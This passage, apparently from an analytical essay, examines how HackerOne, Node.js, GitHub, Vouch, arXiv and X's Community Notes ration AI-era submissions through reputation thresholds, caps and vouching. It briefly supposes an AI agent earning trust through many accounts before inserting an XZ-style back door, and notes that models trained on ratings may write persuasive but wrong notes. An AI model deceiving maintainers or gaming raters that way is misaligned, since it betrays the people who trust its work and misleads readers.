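| Cheats and returns, and others cheat newcomers half the time | 2 | 0 | 2 |

*A simplified version that ignores members who leave and newcomers who meet each other.*

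If members trust newcomers, people can gain by cheating and returning as newcomers, but that gain disappears if members cheat newcomers half the time. Friedman and Resnick call this making newcomers "pay their dues". Honest newcomers are cheated too, because nobody can tell them from a returning cheat. Each newcomer loses an average of 1 point and established members gain only half a point, so the community loses half a point per newcomer. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium produces significantly more cooperation than this one.

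An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would have to deter rich cheats without excluding poor members. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich members care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee would then have to exceed 100 points to deter a rich cheat, but a poor member can expect to gain only about 10 points in total. Friedman and Resnick preferred to have an intermediary issue each person a single permanent name per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary couldn't tell who had which name.

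In the model, reputation is a reason to behave well, not a sign of skill. This assumption fits spammers better than the people who sent curl false reports in good faith. A reputation threshold can keep those people out, but it may not make them more careful.

### How HackerOne scores a reporter

HackerOne measures a reporter's record with Signal, the average number of reputation points per report, on a scale from −10 to 7. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a reporter gains 7 points for a confirmed report, loses 5 for one that the project closes as not applicable, and loses 10 for spam. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, duplicates and reports closed as "informative" don't affect the score, and reporters have no score until more than three of their reports have been closed.

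Suppose a project has confirmed three of someone's reports and closed three as not applicable. Their Signal is

(3 × 7 − 3 × 5) / 6 = 1.0.

A threshold of 1.0 therefore admits people who are right at least half the time, as long as none of their reports is spam. If one of the three rejected reports had been spam, the score would be about 0.17. A reporter who was right one time in six, the average at curl before language models, would score −3 if the other five reports were closed as not applicable.

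### Node.js shuts out newcomers

Node.js received more than 30 vulnerability reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026. Its security team wrote in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that low-quality reports had been increasing for years and now exceeded what it could handle.

The holiday reports were somewhere between two and five times the usual number, depending on the source for the usual rate. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* gives that rate as six or seven a month. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts Node.js, counts 352 reports in the two years before April 2026, or almost 15 a month, although that total includes the surge.

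In January the team set a Signal threshold of 1.0. People below it could still contact the team through the foundation's Slack chat. People with no score could still submit a limited number of reports on HackerOne, so someone with a score of −3 was better off opening a new account. Friedman and Resnick's model predicts this incentive when members trust newcomers.

On 19 February the team withdrew the allowance without giving a reason, so newcomers also had to use Slack. Returning offenders may have been a problem, but the number of reports was also rising sharply that month, and a team short of time might have done the same.

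Newcomers can now earn a score only by sending reports to other projects. In Friedman and Resnick's model, the members who distrust newcomers also collect the dues from them. Here, by contrast, volunteers at projects with lower thresholds or none do some of the work of vetting newcomers, because they read the early reports that Node.js won't accept.

HackerOne limits this. Its *Signal Requirements* normally give people who don't meet a project's threshold three trial reports, shared among all the projects whose thresholds they don't meet. A confirmed report restores the full three. Anyone who uses all three without a confirmed report has to wait 90 days. Node.js is stricter and directs people with a Signal below 1.0 to Slack, according to its *Security Reporting* page.

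### What happened to the reports

The number of reports didn't fall after the threshold took effect. According to the OpenJS Foundation, reports jumped 4.6-fold in February after AI scanning agents arrived. In March, the first full month with newcomers shut out, Node.js received 65 reports, about twice as many as in the holiday surge. There might have been more without the threshold, but the foundation hasn't published how many people it turned away.

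The evidence on quality is mixed. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) called all of the 30 or so holiday reports invalid. By February, the project's security lead was saying that most reports still weren't vulnerabilities but did describe bugs worth fixing, and that they were so alike they probably came from the same tools. The lead proposed handling all reports in public, since anyone with a capable model could find the same flaws. Curl adopted a version of this in October for its less serious reports.

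Node.js also fixed more vulnerabilities per release. The usual number had been six or seven, but the January release fixed eight, the March release nine, and the June release 13 or 18 (the foundation's update gives both figures). The Hacker News' *Node.js Fixes 16 Flaws, Including HTTP/2 Bugs That Crash Servers* (2026) reports another 16 in November.

The threshold probably contributed little to this improvement. Curl's reports improved at about the same time, although curl accepted newcomers and had found that the threat of losing reputation didn't stop bad reports. Better tools explain both improvements. The Node.js team had also started requiring examples in JavaScript, so volunteers no longer had to translate them from Python. It was also using a language model to estimate whether a report was valid.

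Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the number of reports across the platform in the third quarter of 2026 was 130 percent above the previous year. Lee adds that the ratio of good reports to bad is improving but gives no figure. HackerOne had encouraged projects to use Signal thresholds, but it had also introduced identity checks and programs that close clear-cut reports automatically, so its results can't show what the thresholds achieve alone.

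### The bounty fund runs out

Node.js stopped paying rewards for security reports that spring because the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, had stopped accepting submissions. The fund had paid Node.js' reporters since 2016 and had also paid curl's. As a volunteer project, Node.js had no budget to replace it, according to its announcement, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

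Curl ended its bounty because money encouraged people to invent problems. The Internet Bug Bounty paused payouts because, HackerOne said, AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). The fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80 percent going to people who found flaws and 20 percent to fixing them. Paying for more discoveries mostly lengthens the backlog if maintainers already have more real flaws than they can fix.

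For several months, Node.js admitted mainly experienced reporters but had no money to pay them. Some may have gone elsewhere, but the project still had many real flaws to fix in June and November. In September the OpenJS Foundation announced a replacement fund that will split its money equally between bounties and maintainers. Partners contribute at least $100,000 a year.

### Limits on pull requests

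GitHub's maintainers have a similar problem with pull requests, and the platform gave them several new controls in 2026:

- In February, GitHub (2026) let projects turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people who already have permission to change the code.
- In June, GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once. Projects can exempt people they trust.
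- Later that month, GitHub (2026) let projects accept issues, the usual form for bug reports and requests, only from collaborators.
- In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) extended the cap to all of an organization's projects at once.

The first and third controls shut out everyone without write access, however good their record. The cap is a rate limit, like curl's limit of two. Pull requests that an AI agent opens count toward its user's cap, but drafts don't. One developer objected that people could use drafts to get around the limit, and GitHub replied that maintainers can filter out drafts.

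The evidence that caps on pull requests work consists of maintainers' comments. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three who like the feature, including one from the AI project AutoGPT who said, "It's helped us want to review pull requests again." That willingness matters when reviewers are volunteers, but GitHub chose the quotations and published no figures on waiting times or the quality of submissions. It reports that developers now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. Because that figure counts only accepted requests, it reflects how much code people are writing but doesn't measure how much of it is unwanted.

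Projects can cap each user's open pull requests at any number from 1 to 1,000. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) chose 20 for the mapping software GRASS to avoid bothering existing collaborators, and exempted nobody so that even a trusted contributor's hijacked account couldn't flood the project. A cap of 20 does little about weak contributions that arrive one or two at a time, and no per-project cap stops someone who sends one pull request to each of several hundred projects. GitHub says it is looking for ways to catch people who do this.

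Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) found limited opposition to the controls. One commenter called the February settings "anti-OSS" and said they would keep new people out of open source. Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse contributions and had been asking for such settings for years.

GitHub also plans to exempt people automatically if they have an old enough account, a previously merged pull request in the project, or membership in the project's organization. A merged pull request is reasonable evidence because a maintainer of that project has judged the person's work. Account age is weaker evidence because a spammer can register many accounts and wait until they qualify.

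### Vouching for strangers

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the infrastructure tool Terraform and the terminal program Ghostty, released a stricter system called Vouch in February 2026. According to Willison (2026), people can't contribute to a project until a trusted person has vouched for them. ArXiv similarly requires some new authors to get an endorsement from an established author.

A project using Vouch keeps a text file of approved and blocked names. When somebody opens a pull request, an automated check looks for their name in the file. A trusted member can add a newcomer by commenting on GitHub, and each project decides who may do this. A project can let people contribute without letting them admit others. If all contributors can admit others, one careless member can let in a stranger who then lets in more.

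Members can also "denounce" someone, which blocks them. In a project that already refuses strangers, this adds little protection against the person's next account, which would be refused anyway. It does warn other members not to vouch for that person, and other projects can use the information. A plain list of names won't automatically remove everyone a bad member has admitted, so somebody has to trace those people and judge each one.

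Projects can combine their lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, so honest newcomers don't have to prove themselves again at each project. But if every project accepts every other project's approvals, anyone approved by the least careful project can contribute to all of them.

A developer has already built such an index. In *Show HN*, rosslazer describes a program that collects Vouch files from across GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to approvals from projects with more stars, GitHub's version of likes. The plan is for projects to use these scores to approve contributors automatically. That would turn a member's personal judgement back into a number that depends partly on stars, which anyone with a free account can give.

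There is little evidence yet of how Vouch affects a project's queue. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, recorded 3,024 stars eleven days after Hashimoto created the project, which shows that many developers were interested. A useful test would compare how many pull requests a project received, how many it merged and how many came from first-time contributors before and after it adopted Vouch.

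### Who gets shut out

Requiring a track record excludes capable newcomers along with careless ones, and the harm depends on how many of the newcomers' reports are real. Suppose newcomers send a project 40 vulnerability reports a month. Refusing them all would miss two real vulnerabilities if 5 percent of the reports are real, as at curl in mid-2025, and six if 15 percent are, as at curl the following April. A threshold that made sense in January could therefore be too strict by summer, when a newcomer with a good tool is more likely to be right.

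Node.js's Slack channel reduces this loss, but a newcomer has to find the right volunteer and start a private conversation. The volunteer then receives the report outside the system that tracks the others. Signal also disadvantages people who find ordinary bugs. Someone with ten useful reports that projects closed as informative has no more of a score than someone who has never sent one.

HackerOne's identity check excludes other people. Since the summer, reporters have had to prove who they are before submitting to any program that pays bounties. They must be at least 18, provide a physical identity document and renew the check every year, and they may have to take a live selfie, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. Programs that don't pay are exempt. The check makes it harder to escape a bad record, much as Friedman and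 Resnick's permanent names would, but it also reveals each reporter's identity to HackerOne, which their design avoided.

Vouching doesn't require a document or a score, so it is easier for beginners who know somebody in the project but harder for those who don't, especially if the project also limits issues to collaborators, which leaves them nowhere to introduce themselves. A rule about the contribution instead of the person avoids much of this. GitHub tells researchers in its bounty program to prepare a working demonstration of a flaw before they report it, and says it still welcomes newcomers. Language models can now write such demonstrations too, but one that runs still saves the reviewer work.

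### What a record predicts when an agent does the work

People can buy records as well as earn them. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which reputation still signals skill when names are traded, but more weakly. Yearly identity checks make a HackerOne account harder to sell, although its owner could still submit other people's reports for a fee. Anyone who obtained the password to a GitHub account would also get the benefit of its age and merged pull requests.

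A patient contributor can also build a good record in order to misuse the trust it earns. In 2024 a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, put a hidden back door into it after more than two years of mostly useful work. An AI agent could do similar work through many accounts at once, sending small, correct fixes until each account had earned some trust. Projects would get some good fixes, but they couldn't treat the resulting records as evidence of good intentions.

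More often, the trouble will come from honest people who earned a high Signal by checking every finding by hand and then start sending whatever an agent produces. A person with 50 confirmed reports in the past year and no failures has a Signal of 7. Their score would fall to 1.0 only after another 50 reports were closed as not applicable. The score changes only when a project closes a report, so an agent could send all 50 before the first one counted. A cap on open reports would prevent this, which is a good reason to combine a threshold with a rate limit.

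A good record may still predict quality if it reflects a habit of checking findings. If two people run the same scanner, the one who discards its false findings will send better reports. But if the tool produces most of the report, as the near-identical reports to Node.js suggest, a person's record will be a weaker predictor of the quality of their next one.

HackerOne's thresholds use only the last 365 days, so by spring 2027 they will exclude all work from before the February surge. Scores will then mostly reflect how well people use these tools. HackerOne could already test how well the older scores still predict which reports will be confirmed. It could take people who had the same Signal in January 2026 and compare the share of their reports that projects confirmed before and after the agents arrived.

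## arXiv: a monthly cap on each submitter

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has limited each submitter to two papers a month. The cap applies to everyone, however good their record, whereas Node.js restricts who may send it reports. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, but the total is a poor measure of whether the cap is working.

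### From submission to announcement

ArXiv reviews papers before publication, but much more lightly than a journal does. Its moderators decide whether a paper is suitable for the site and which subject category it belongs in, and they give authors no feedback. A journal's referees try to judge whether a paper is sound and tell the authors what to fix.

A new arXiv author first needs an endorsement from an established author, much as newcomers to some GitHub projects need a member to vouch for them. Software and staff then check each submitted paper, and a volunteer moderator with expertise in the subject evaluates it. arXiv has about 300 of these moderators, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026).

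Moderators can reject a paper because it contains no original research or would need heavy revision, which is often easy to see. They can also reject it because it isn't novel or significant enough, which takes longer to judge because the moderator has to know what others in the field have already done.

When software or a moderator flags a paper, arXiv puts it on hold for closer review and often rejects it. Authors whose earlier papers arXiv delayed or declined can expect more scrutiny on later submissions, so reputation counts informally.

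An author can appeal a rejection, but arXiv may require that a journal accept the paper first. The chairs who oversee each group of subjects check whether moderators followed the procedure and seldom overrule them on a paper's content. The decision on an appeal is final and comes without an explanation.

### Earlier restrictions

ArXiv had tightened its rules several times before the cap. In 2024 it limited each person to three active submissions (in effect, papers still waiting for a decision).

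In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped considering review articles, which survey other people's work, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless authors can prove that a journal or conference has already accepted the paper after peer review. ArXiv announced the change in *Attention Authors* (2025). The Decoder reports that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated.

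Under this rule, arXiv's moderators have less work because they rely on referees elsewhere, much as Node.js relies on other projects to vet newcomers. But those referees are busy too. Dahl (2026), who runs the journal submission system ScholarOne, reports that its journals received 33 percent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with an increase of 17 percent the year before.

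In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement. Until then an academic email address had been enough, according to Gault (2026).

In May arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Wikipedia's editors look for much the same signs under G15. After the suspension, arXiv may ask the author to submit only peer-reviewed work, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

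Research integrity experts welcomed the suspensions but warned that arXiv might be unable to enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The rule also does nothing about a worthless paper whose author has removed the fake references. Sigurðsson said there were plenty of tools for catching such papers. The hard part is testing and installing them, because each soon goes out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

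### How fast submissions grew

The September figures below come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of the cap. The 2022 figure comes from Cutts.

| Month | Submissions | Average monthly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 17,271 | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 0.8% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 2.8% |

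Submissions grew no faster in the 22 months after ChatGPT's release than in the six years before it. The surge came after September 2024. One possible reason is that early chatbots only made papers easier to write, while later tools also do much of the research. Gault mentions researchers using language models to search large data sets, write code and design parts of experiments.

Boboris reports that September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 per 100 papers. Split equally among 300 moderators, those papers would come to about 135 each. But the load is uneven because submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, and an expert in algebraic geometry can't do much to help moderate them.

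Low-quality papers also add to the moderators' work. ArXiv complains of "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. In July Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the rejection rate had risen and that the number of papers on hold had risen even faster, but the article gives no figures for either.

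### The rules of the cap

Moderators could already limit an individual's submissions at their own discretion. They did this when someone submitted far more papers than a person could normally write. Boboris explains that AI has made that practical limit uncertain, and calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what authors who use AI should be allowed to do and improves its own tools. The cap works as follows:

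- Each person may submit two new papers per calendar month, counting all subject categories together.
- Nobody may have more than three active submissions at once.
- A paper uses up one of its submitter's two slots but none of its co-authors'.
- A rejected paper counts, because moderators have spent time on it.
- A paper that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces it doesn't count.
- A paper on hold doesn't use up a slot in the following month.

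Revisions have a separate limit of one a week, which applies only after a paper's fifth version. ArXiv may also ask particular authors to submit less than the cap allows.

The limit on active submissions matters most when moderators fall behind. Someone whose two October papers are still on hold on 1 November can submit one more and then has to wait for a decision. Delays in review therefore reduce new submissions, as they do under curl's limit of two open pull requests.

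Because rejected papers count toward the cap, authors have a reason to be selective. Someone with three finished drafts used to lose little by submitting all of them, but now does better to submit the strongest two. Deleted papers don't count, which encourages authors to withdraw a doubtful paper before anyone reads it. But unless arXiv prevents it, an author could also wait until a moderator puts a paper on hold, then delete it and submit another. The deleted paper would take up moderators' time without counting toward the cap.

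### A record in the first month

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, 4.4 percent more than in September. That growth was faster than the average rate of the previous two years, which would have brought October's total to about 41,500.

That is weak evidence that the cap failed, because growth had already sped up. Times Higher Education reported that arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, so growth from then to September averaged up to 5 percent a month. October's growth was slightly slow by that standard. Conference deadlines and holidays also make some months busier than others. October has one more day than September, but both months had 22 weekdays this year.

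The cap could also be working without reducing the total much. Suppose 1,000 people had each been submitting five papers a month. Cutting them to two would remove 3,000 papers, about 7 percent of September's total. If co-authors submitted half of those papers instead, the total would fall by only 1,500, which isn't much more than a month's usual growth. Most researchers probably never submit more than two papers in a month, so the cap doesn't affect them. The cap also doesn't limit the total. At two papers each, 21,076 people could submit October's 42,152.

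The published totals may not include the papers that arXiv most wants to stop. In March 2026 arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page gave an all-time total of 2,980,812 submissions. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv had moved in from elsewhere gives exactly the number of articles then available, 2,983,243, so the all-time total excludes papers that moderators rejected. If arXiv counts each month in the same way, a large fall in rejected papers would save moderators a lot of time without changing the monthly totals.

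Submissions per person would be better evidence. ArXiv could identify everyone who submitted three or more papers in September, then count separately how many papers they and their co-authors submitted in October. If the co-authors' submissions rose by as much as the original submitters' fell, the cap only changed who uploaded the papers. ArXiv could also publish rejection rates and the number of support tickets per 100 submissions, which would show whether moderators had less to do.

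Hold times would show whether other authors benefited from the cap, and people outside arXiv could estimate some of these times. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, a paper gets its identifier when arXiv announces it, not when the author submits it, and the identifier includes the month. A paper submitted on 10 October with a November identifier therefore waited at least three weeks. If such papers became rarer after the cap, that would suggest that long holds had too, although the comparison would miss rejected papers and those still waiting.

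Counts of submissions over time depend on which date the search uses. In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang (2026) checked a claim that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics had roughly doubled. The search behind the claim found 780 papers for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025, but it used each paper's most recent submission date. This inflates recent totals, because an old paper that is revised gets counted in a later month. Chang repeated the search with the original dates.

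November's total can't settle the question either, because it has the same weaknesses as October's. Unless submissions changed much more than usual, it would mostly add another point to an already unsteady trend.

### The pace of science

Avasthi (2026), who supports open science, objects to the cap because it makes the number of papers researchers can share depend on how many hours volunteers have. A scientist with AI tools and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi thinks arXiv should speed up its checks instead of slowing these researchers down, since their work is often the most worth sharing openly.

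However, the cap restricts only new papers. A fast-moving group can still put several results into one paper or, because the limit on revisions is loose, add them to a paper it has already posted. Cutts points out that publishing more isn't the same as making progress, and suggests that slowing down might do some good.

Avasthi's argument is stronger for small results. Sharing a failed experiment or a single figure with its data can save another laboratory months of work, and Avasthi thinks preprint servers exist so that authors can decide when such results are ready to share. ArXiv instead asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared". Authors limited to two papers a month will probably leave out small results first, even sound ones.

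Moderators' hours limited how fast papers appeared even before the cap. Without a cap, one author's 20 weak papers can delay many other people's good ones. The cap makes the prolific author wait instead, which seems fairer. It is harder to justify if software can take over much of the checking, so it matters whether arXiv improves its tools while the cap is in force.

### Careful and careless authors

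Avasthi also asks why arXiv limits everyone when it blames only a small share of authors. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, and a student may want to post the chapters of a thesis. A paper mill, a business that sells fake or worthless papers, can avoid the cap by having a different person submit each one. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do the same. ArXiv itself tells co-authors to coordinate who submits.

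ArXiv's figures support Avasthi more strongly than Avasthi's post suggests. The post contrasts sixfold growth in the AI category with a doubling in other categories, but the doubling was for the whole site, including AI, so the other categories together must have grown by less. A physicist in a quiet category faces the same limit as someone in the category that grew most.

Moderators already had the power to limit only careless authors. To use it, they have to read enough of someone's papers to judge them, and arXiv lacks the capacity for that reading. Enforcing a cap of two submissions a month takes no expertise, and arXiv can do it without accusing anyone of using AI or mistaking a non-native speaker's prose for a machine's.

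Honest groups can also divide submissions among co-authors, so a laboratory with three finished papers may lose very little. People who work alone cannot do this. A student with five single-author chapters would need three calendar months to post them all, and each rejection would use up another slot.

Paper mills also need accounts, and the endorsement rule makes extra ones harder to get if endorsers are careful. The cap would do almost nothing on a site like Moltbook, where one person could register thousands of agents.

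ArXiv could soften the limit by returning a slot whenever moderators accept a paper. HackerOne does something similar when it restores a newcomer's trial reports after one is confirmed. An author whose papers were all acceptable could then keep submitting, while someone with two rejections would have to wait until the next month. But good papers take up moderators' time too, so this version would do less to limit their total workload. It would also reward people who submit thin papers that are just good enough to pass.

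Avasthi would rather have arXiv look at how a paper was produced. Papers linked to their data, code and a record of how the authors used AI would go through quickly, while papers with none of these would wait for a closer look. Software could check whether the statistics follow from the data. This would be useful in experimental fields, but a theoretical paper may have no data to deposit. An AI agent can also produce code and a plausible work record, although faking them consistently should be harder than writing only the paper.

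Avasthi notes that arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust the cap but hasn't set any conditions for ending it, which is a reasonable complaint about a temporary measure. Figures on hold times and rejections would let authors judge whether their delays were doing any good.

### How others ration submissions

Some preprint servers have restricted what they accept rather than how much each person submits. OSF Preprints, a general server, paused submissions indefinitely in August 2025, according to Cutts, but community-run servers on the same platform stayed open.

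SocArXiv, one of these community servers, now takes only social science and has suspended submissions of technical AI research. It also requires submitters to have an ORCID, an identifier that researchers keep across publishers. It still accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20 percent more than the year before, while its rejection rate rose sharply. When it changed its rules, it had no software to assign papers to moderators by subject, so every moderator saw every paper. Narrowing the range of subjects therefore helped more than it would at arXiv, where moderators already specialise.

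ICLR, a large machine learning conference, instead links submissions to reviewing. For its 2027 meeting, it limits papers from groups of authors that include no reviewer. The previous year, organisers rejected a quarter of such papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Many were still excellent, so refusing all such papers would have lost good work.

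This rule slows submissions and may also increase review capacity, because authors who want to submit more have a reason to volunteer as reviewers. ICLR also limits each author to 20 papers, counting everyone named on a paper, so authors can't avoid the limit by taking turns to submit. At arXiv, counting every author against a limit of two would stop a supervisor from appearing on papers by three students in the same month. ArXiv can't easily tie submissions to reviewing either, because its moderators are a small group of experts approved by its committees and staff, not a large pool of fellow authors.

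## Community Notes on X: machine writers and human raters

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, gives each AI writer a daily allowance based on how people rated its earlier notes, whereas arXiv gives every submitter the same monthly limit. It also labels AI-written notes. X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025, and by May 2026 they were producing about half of the notes that ordinary users saw. But only people may rate notes, and most notes never receive a decision.

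### How a note reaches readers

Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021, when X was still called Twitter. Volunteers called contributors write short notes with sources about posts they think are misleading. Other contributors rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons for their choice. Software then gives the note one of three statuses: Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings. Only Helpful notes appear to everyone under the post.

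Readers with a verified phone number can also request a note. According to a 2024 copy of its guide, Community Notes allows five requests a day at first. The limit may then change with the requester's reputation, rising if their requests lead to helpful notes and falling if people don't think the posts needed a note.

The scoring software looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of its model:

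predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The software estimates each note's helpfulness and each rater's viewpoint by finding the values that best fit people's past ratings. The estimated viewpoints closely match political leaning, according to Li and Bakker (2026) in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. A note becomes Helpful when its estimated helpfulness passes a threshold.

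Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, the threshold is 0.4 and all raters have a leniency of 0. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning ones +1. Two notes get 100 ratings each:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 81 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 3 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 84% | 75% |
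| Note's viewpoint | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but mostly because more left-leaning people rated it. The model predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 from left-leaning raters and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 from right-leaning raters, which matches how each group rated the note. After accounting for this political difference, the model gives note A a helpfulness score of only 0.30, so X shows note B instead.

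A note also needs enough ratings for X to show it. The software pulls every helpfulness term toward zero, and according to Li and Bakker the pull matters most when a note has few ratings. In a simplified version, a note keeps n/(n + k) of its score after n ratings, where k sets the strength of the pull. If k is 5, note B scores 0.43 with 100 ratings but 0.30 with ten ratings in the same proportions, which is too low to be shown. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by X's own team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

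### How people earn the right to write

New contributors can rate notes but need a Rating Impact of at least 5 to write them. According to Social Media Today, this score rises when someone rates a note before it has a status and the rating helps identify it as Helpful or Not Helpful. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes the company as saying the rule had improved notes so much that it was extending it to existing contributors. Those who scored below 5 could no longer write notes until they had raised their score by rating. Writers whose notes too often end up Not Helpful also lose the ability to write and have to earn it back by rating.

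This incidentally helps the queue because, like ICLR's rule for authors, it gets people who want to submit work to do some reviewing first. AI writers can't rate, so they add notes but no ratings.

### The case for machine writers

Li and colleagues, who included X employees, proposed in 2025 that people and language models should both write notes but only people should rate them. They argued that trust in the program comes from who rates the notes, so people could still trust it if models wrote notes too. Models would write notes faster and in greater numbers, and would learn from the ratings what people with different views find helpful.

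They named four risks. A model that learns to please raters may write persuasive notes that are wrong. People may stop writing notes if machines write most of them. Notes may converge on one bland, inoffensive style. And the volume of notes may overwhelm the raters.

The proposed remedies were mostly ideas for research. To help a rater spot a note's flaws, two AIs could argue for and against it. Software could group near-identical notes or adapt an approved note to similar posts. Training could reward unusual approaches as well as high scores, to avoid bland notes. AI assistants could also help human writers, though this might make human notes blander too.

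### The admission test and the daily allowance

X opened the program to AI writers soon afterward. Anyone can build one, but it first has to pass an automatic test based on its 50 most recent notes. Miller and colleagues describe three checks:

- At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links.
- At least 98 percent must get past a filter for harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past ratings scores whether each note addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30 percent of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of Helpful notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the bottom twentieth.

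None of these verifies that a note is true. A note could pass while citing a real page that doesn't support its claim, the most common fault in the machine-written Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education reviewed.

By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the test and 32 of them had published notes. Only five had failed the third check. Most of the others had either never submitted 50 notes or had passed but published nothing.

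After the test, an AI writer's allowance depends mainly on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that became Helpful minus the number that became Not Helpful, divided by the total number of its notes counted. The main calculation covers the last 14 days and excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
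| 20% or more | 500 |

If 15 of an AI writer's 100 counted notes became Helpful and five became Not Helpful, its hit rate is 10 percent and it may publish 50 notes a day. Human writers average 10.4 percent Helpful and 9.0 percent Not Helpful by a similar count, for a hit rate of 1.4 percent. Under the same rules, a typical person would be allowed about five notes a day.

The allowance also falls quickly when a writer's notes get worse. It drops to five notes a day if three of the writer's last five decided notes were Not Helpful, and to two if eight of the last ten were. HackerOne's Signal reacts much more slowly. A writer also can't suddenly flood the queue, because its allowance is capped at five times its recent daily average or five notes, whichever is higher. But a verdict typically takes about six hours, and a writer with the top allowance could publish 125 notes in that time.

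Deleted notes still count toward the limit and the hit rate, so a writer can't withdraw a bad note and try again without penalty, though authors may be able to do so at arXiv. X starts writers on a feed of about 430 posts a day that many users have asked about, and lets those with the best records choose from more than 24,000.

### Who the machine writers are

In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the think tank R Street, Purnell (2026) found that AI writers' share of all notes rose from 0.2 percent in September 2025 to 12.7 percent the following March. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that eight AI writers wrote 50.3 percent of the notes that X showed in the first three weeks of May. It took them to be the work of hobbyists and researchers.

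DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that in September six accounts using X's own program, the Community Writer, produced more than 90 percent of AI notes and 55 percent of all Helpful notes. This put much of the fact-checking back under X's control, which Community Notes was supposed to prevent.

X's main answer is that people still decide which notes appear. Keith Coleman, who oversees the product, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes displayed shows people value them. Miller and colleagues add that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and is subject to the same limits.

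But the limits apply to each account, and the Community Writer has several. Over four weeks in June, it published notes on about 40,000 posts, or roughly 1,400 a day, nearly three times the limit for one account. DiResta also points out that X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an election bot that often can't read official websites because they block automated visitors. When an official answers a rumour on Facebook or X, the bot may have to wait for a journalist to report the answer.

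### How AI notes compare with human ones

Two studies reached nearly opposite results on whether X is more likely to show notes written by AI or by people. Purnell looked at all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X showed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. Li and Bakker built an AI writer, ran it from November to January, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. They found that X showed 13.1 percent of the AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human ones.

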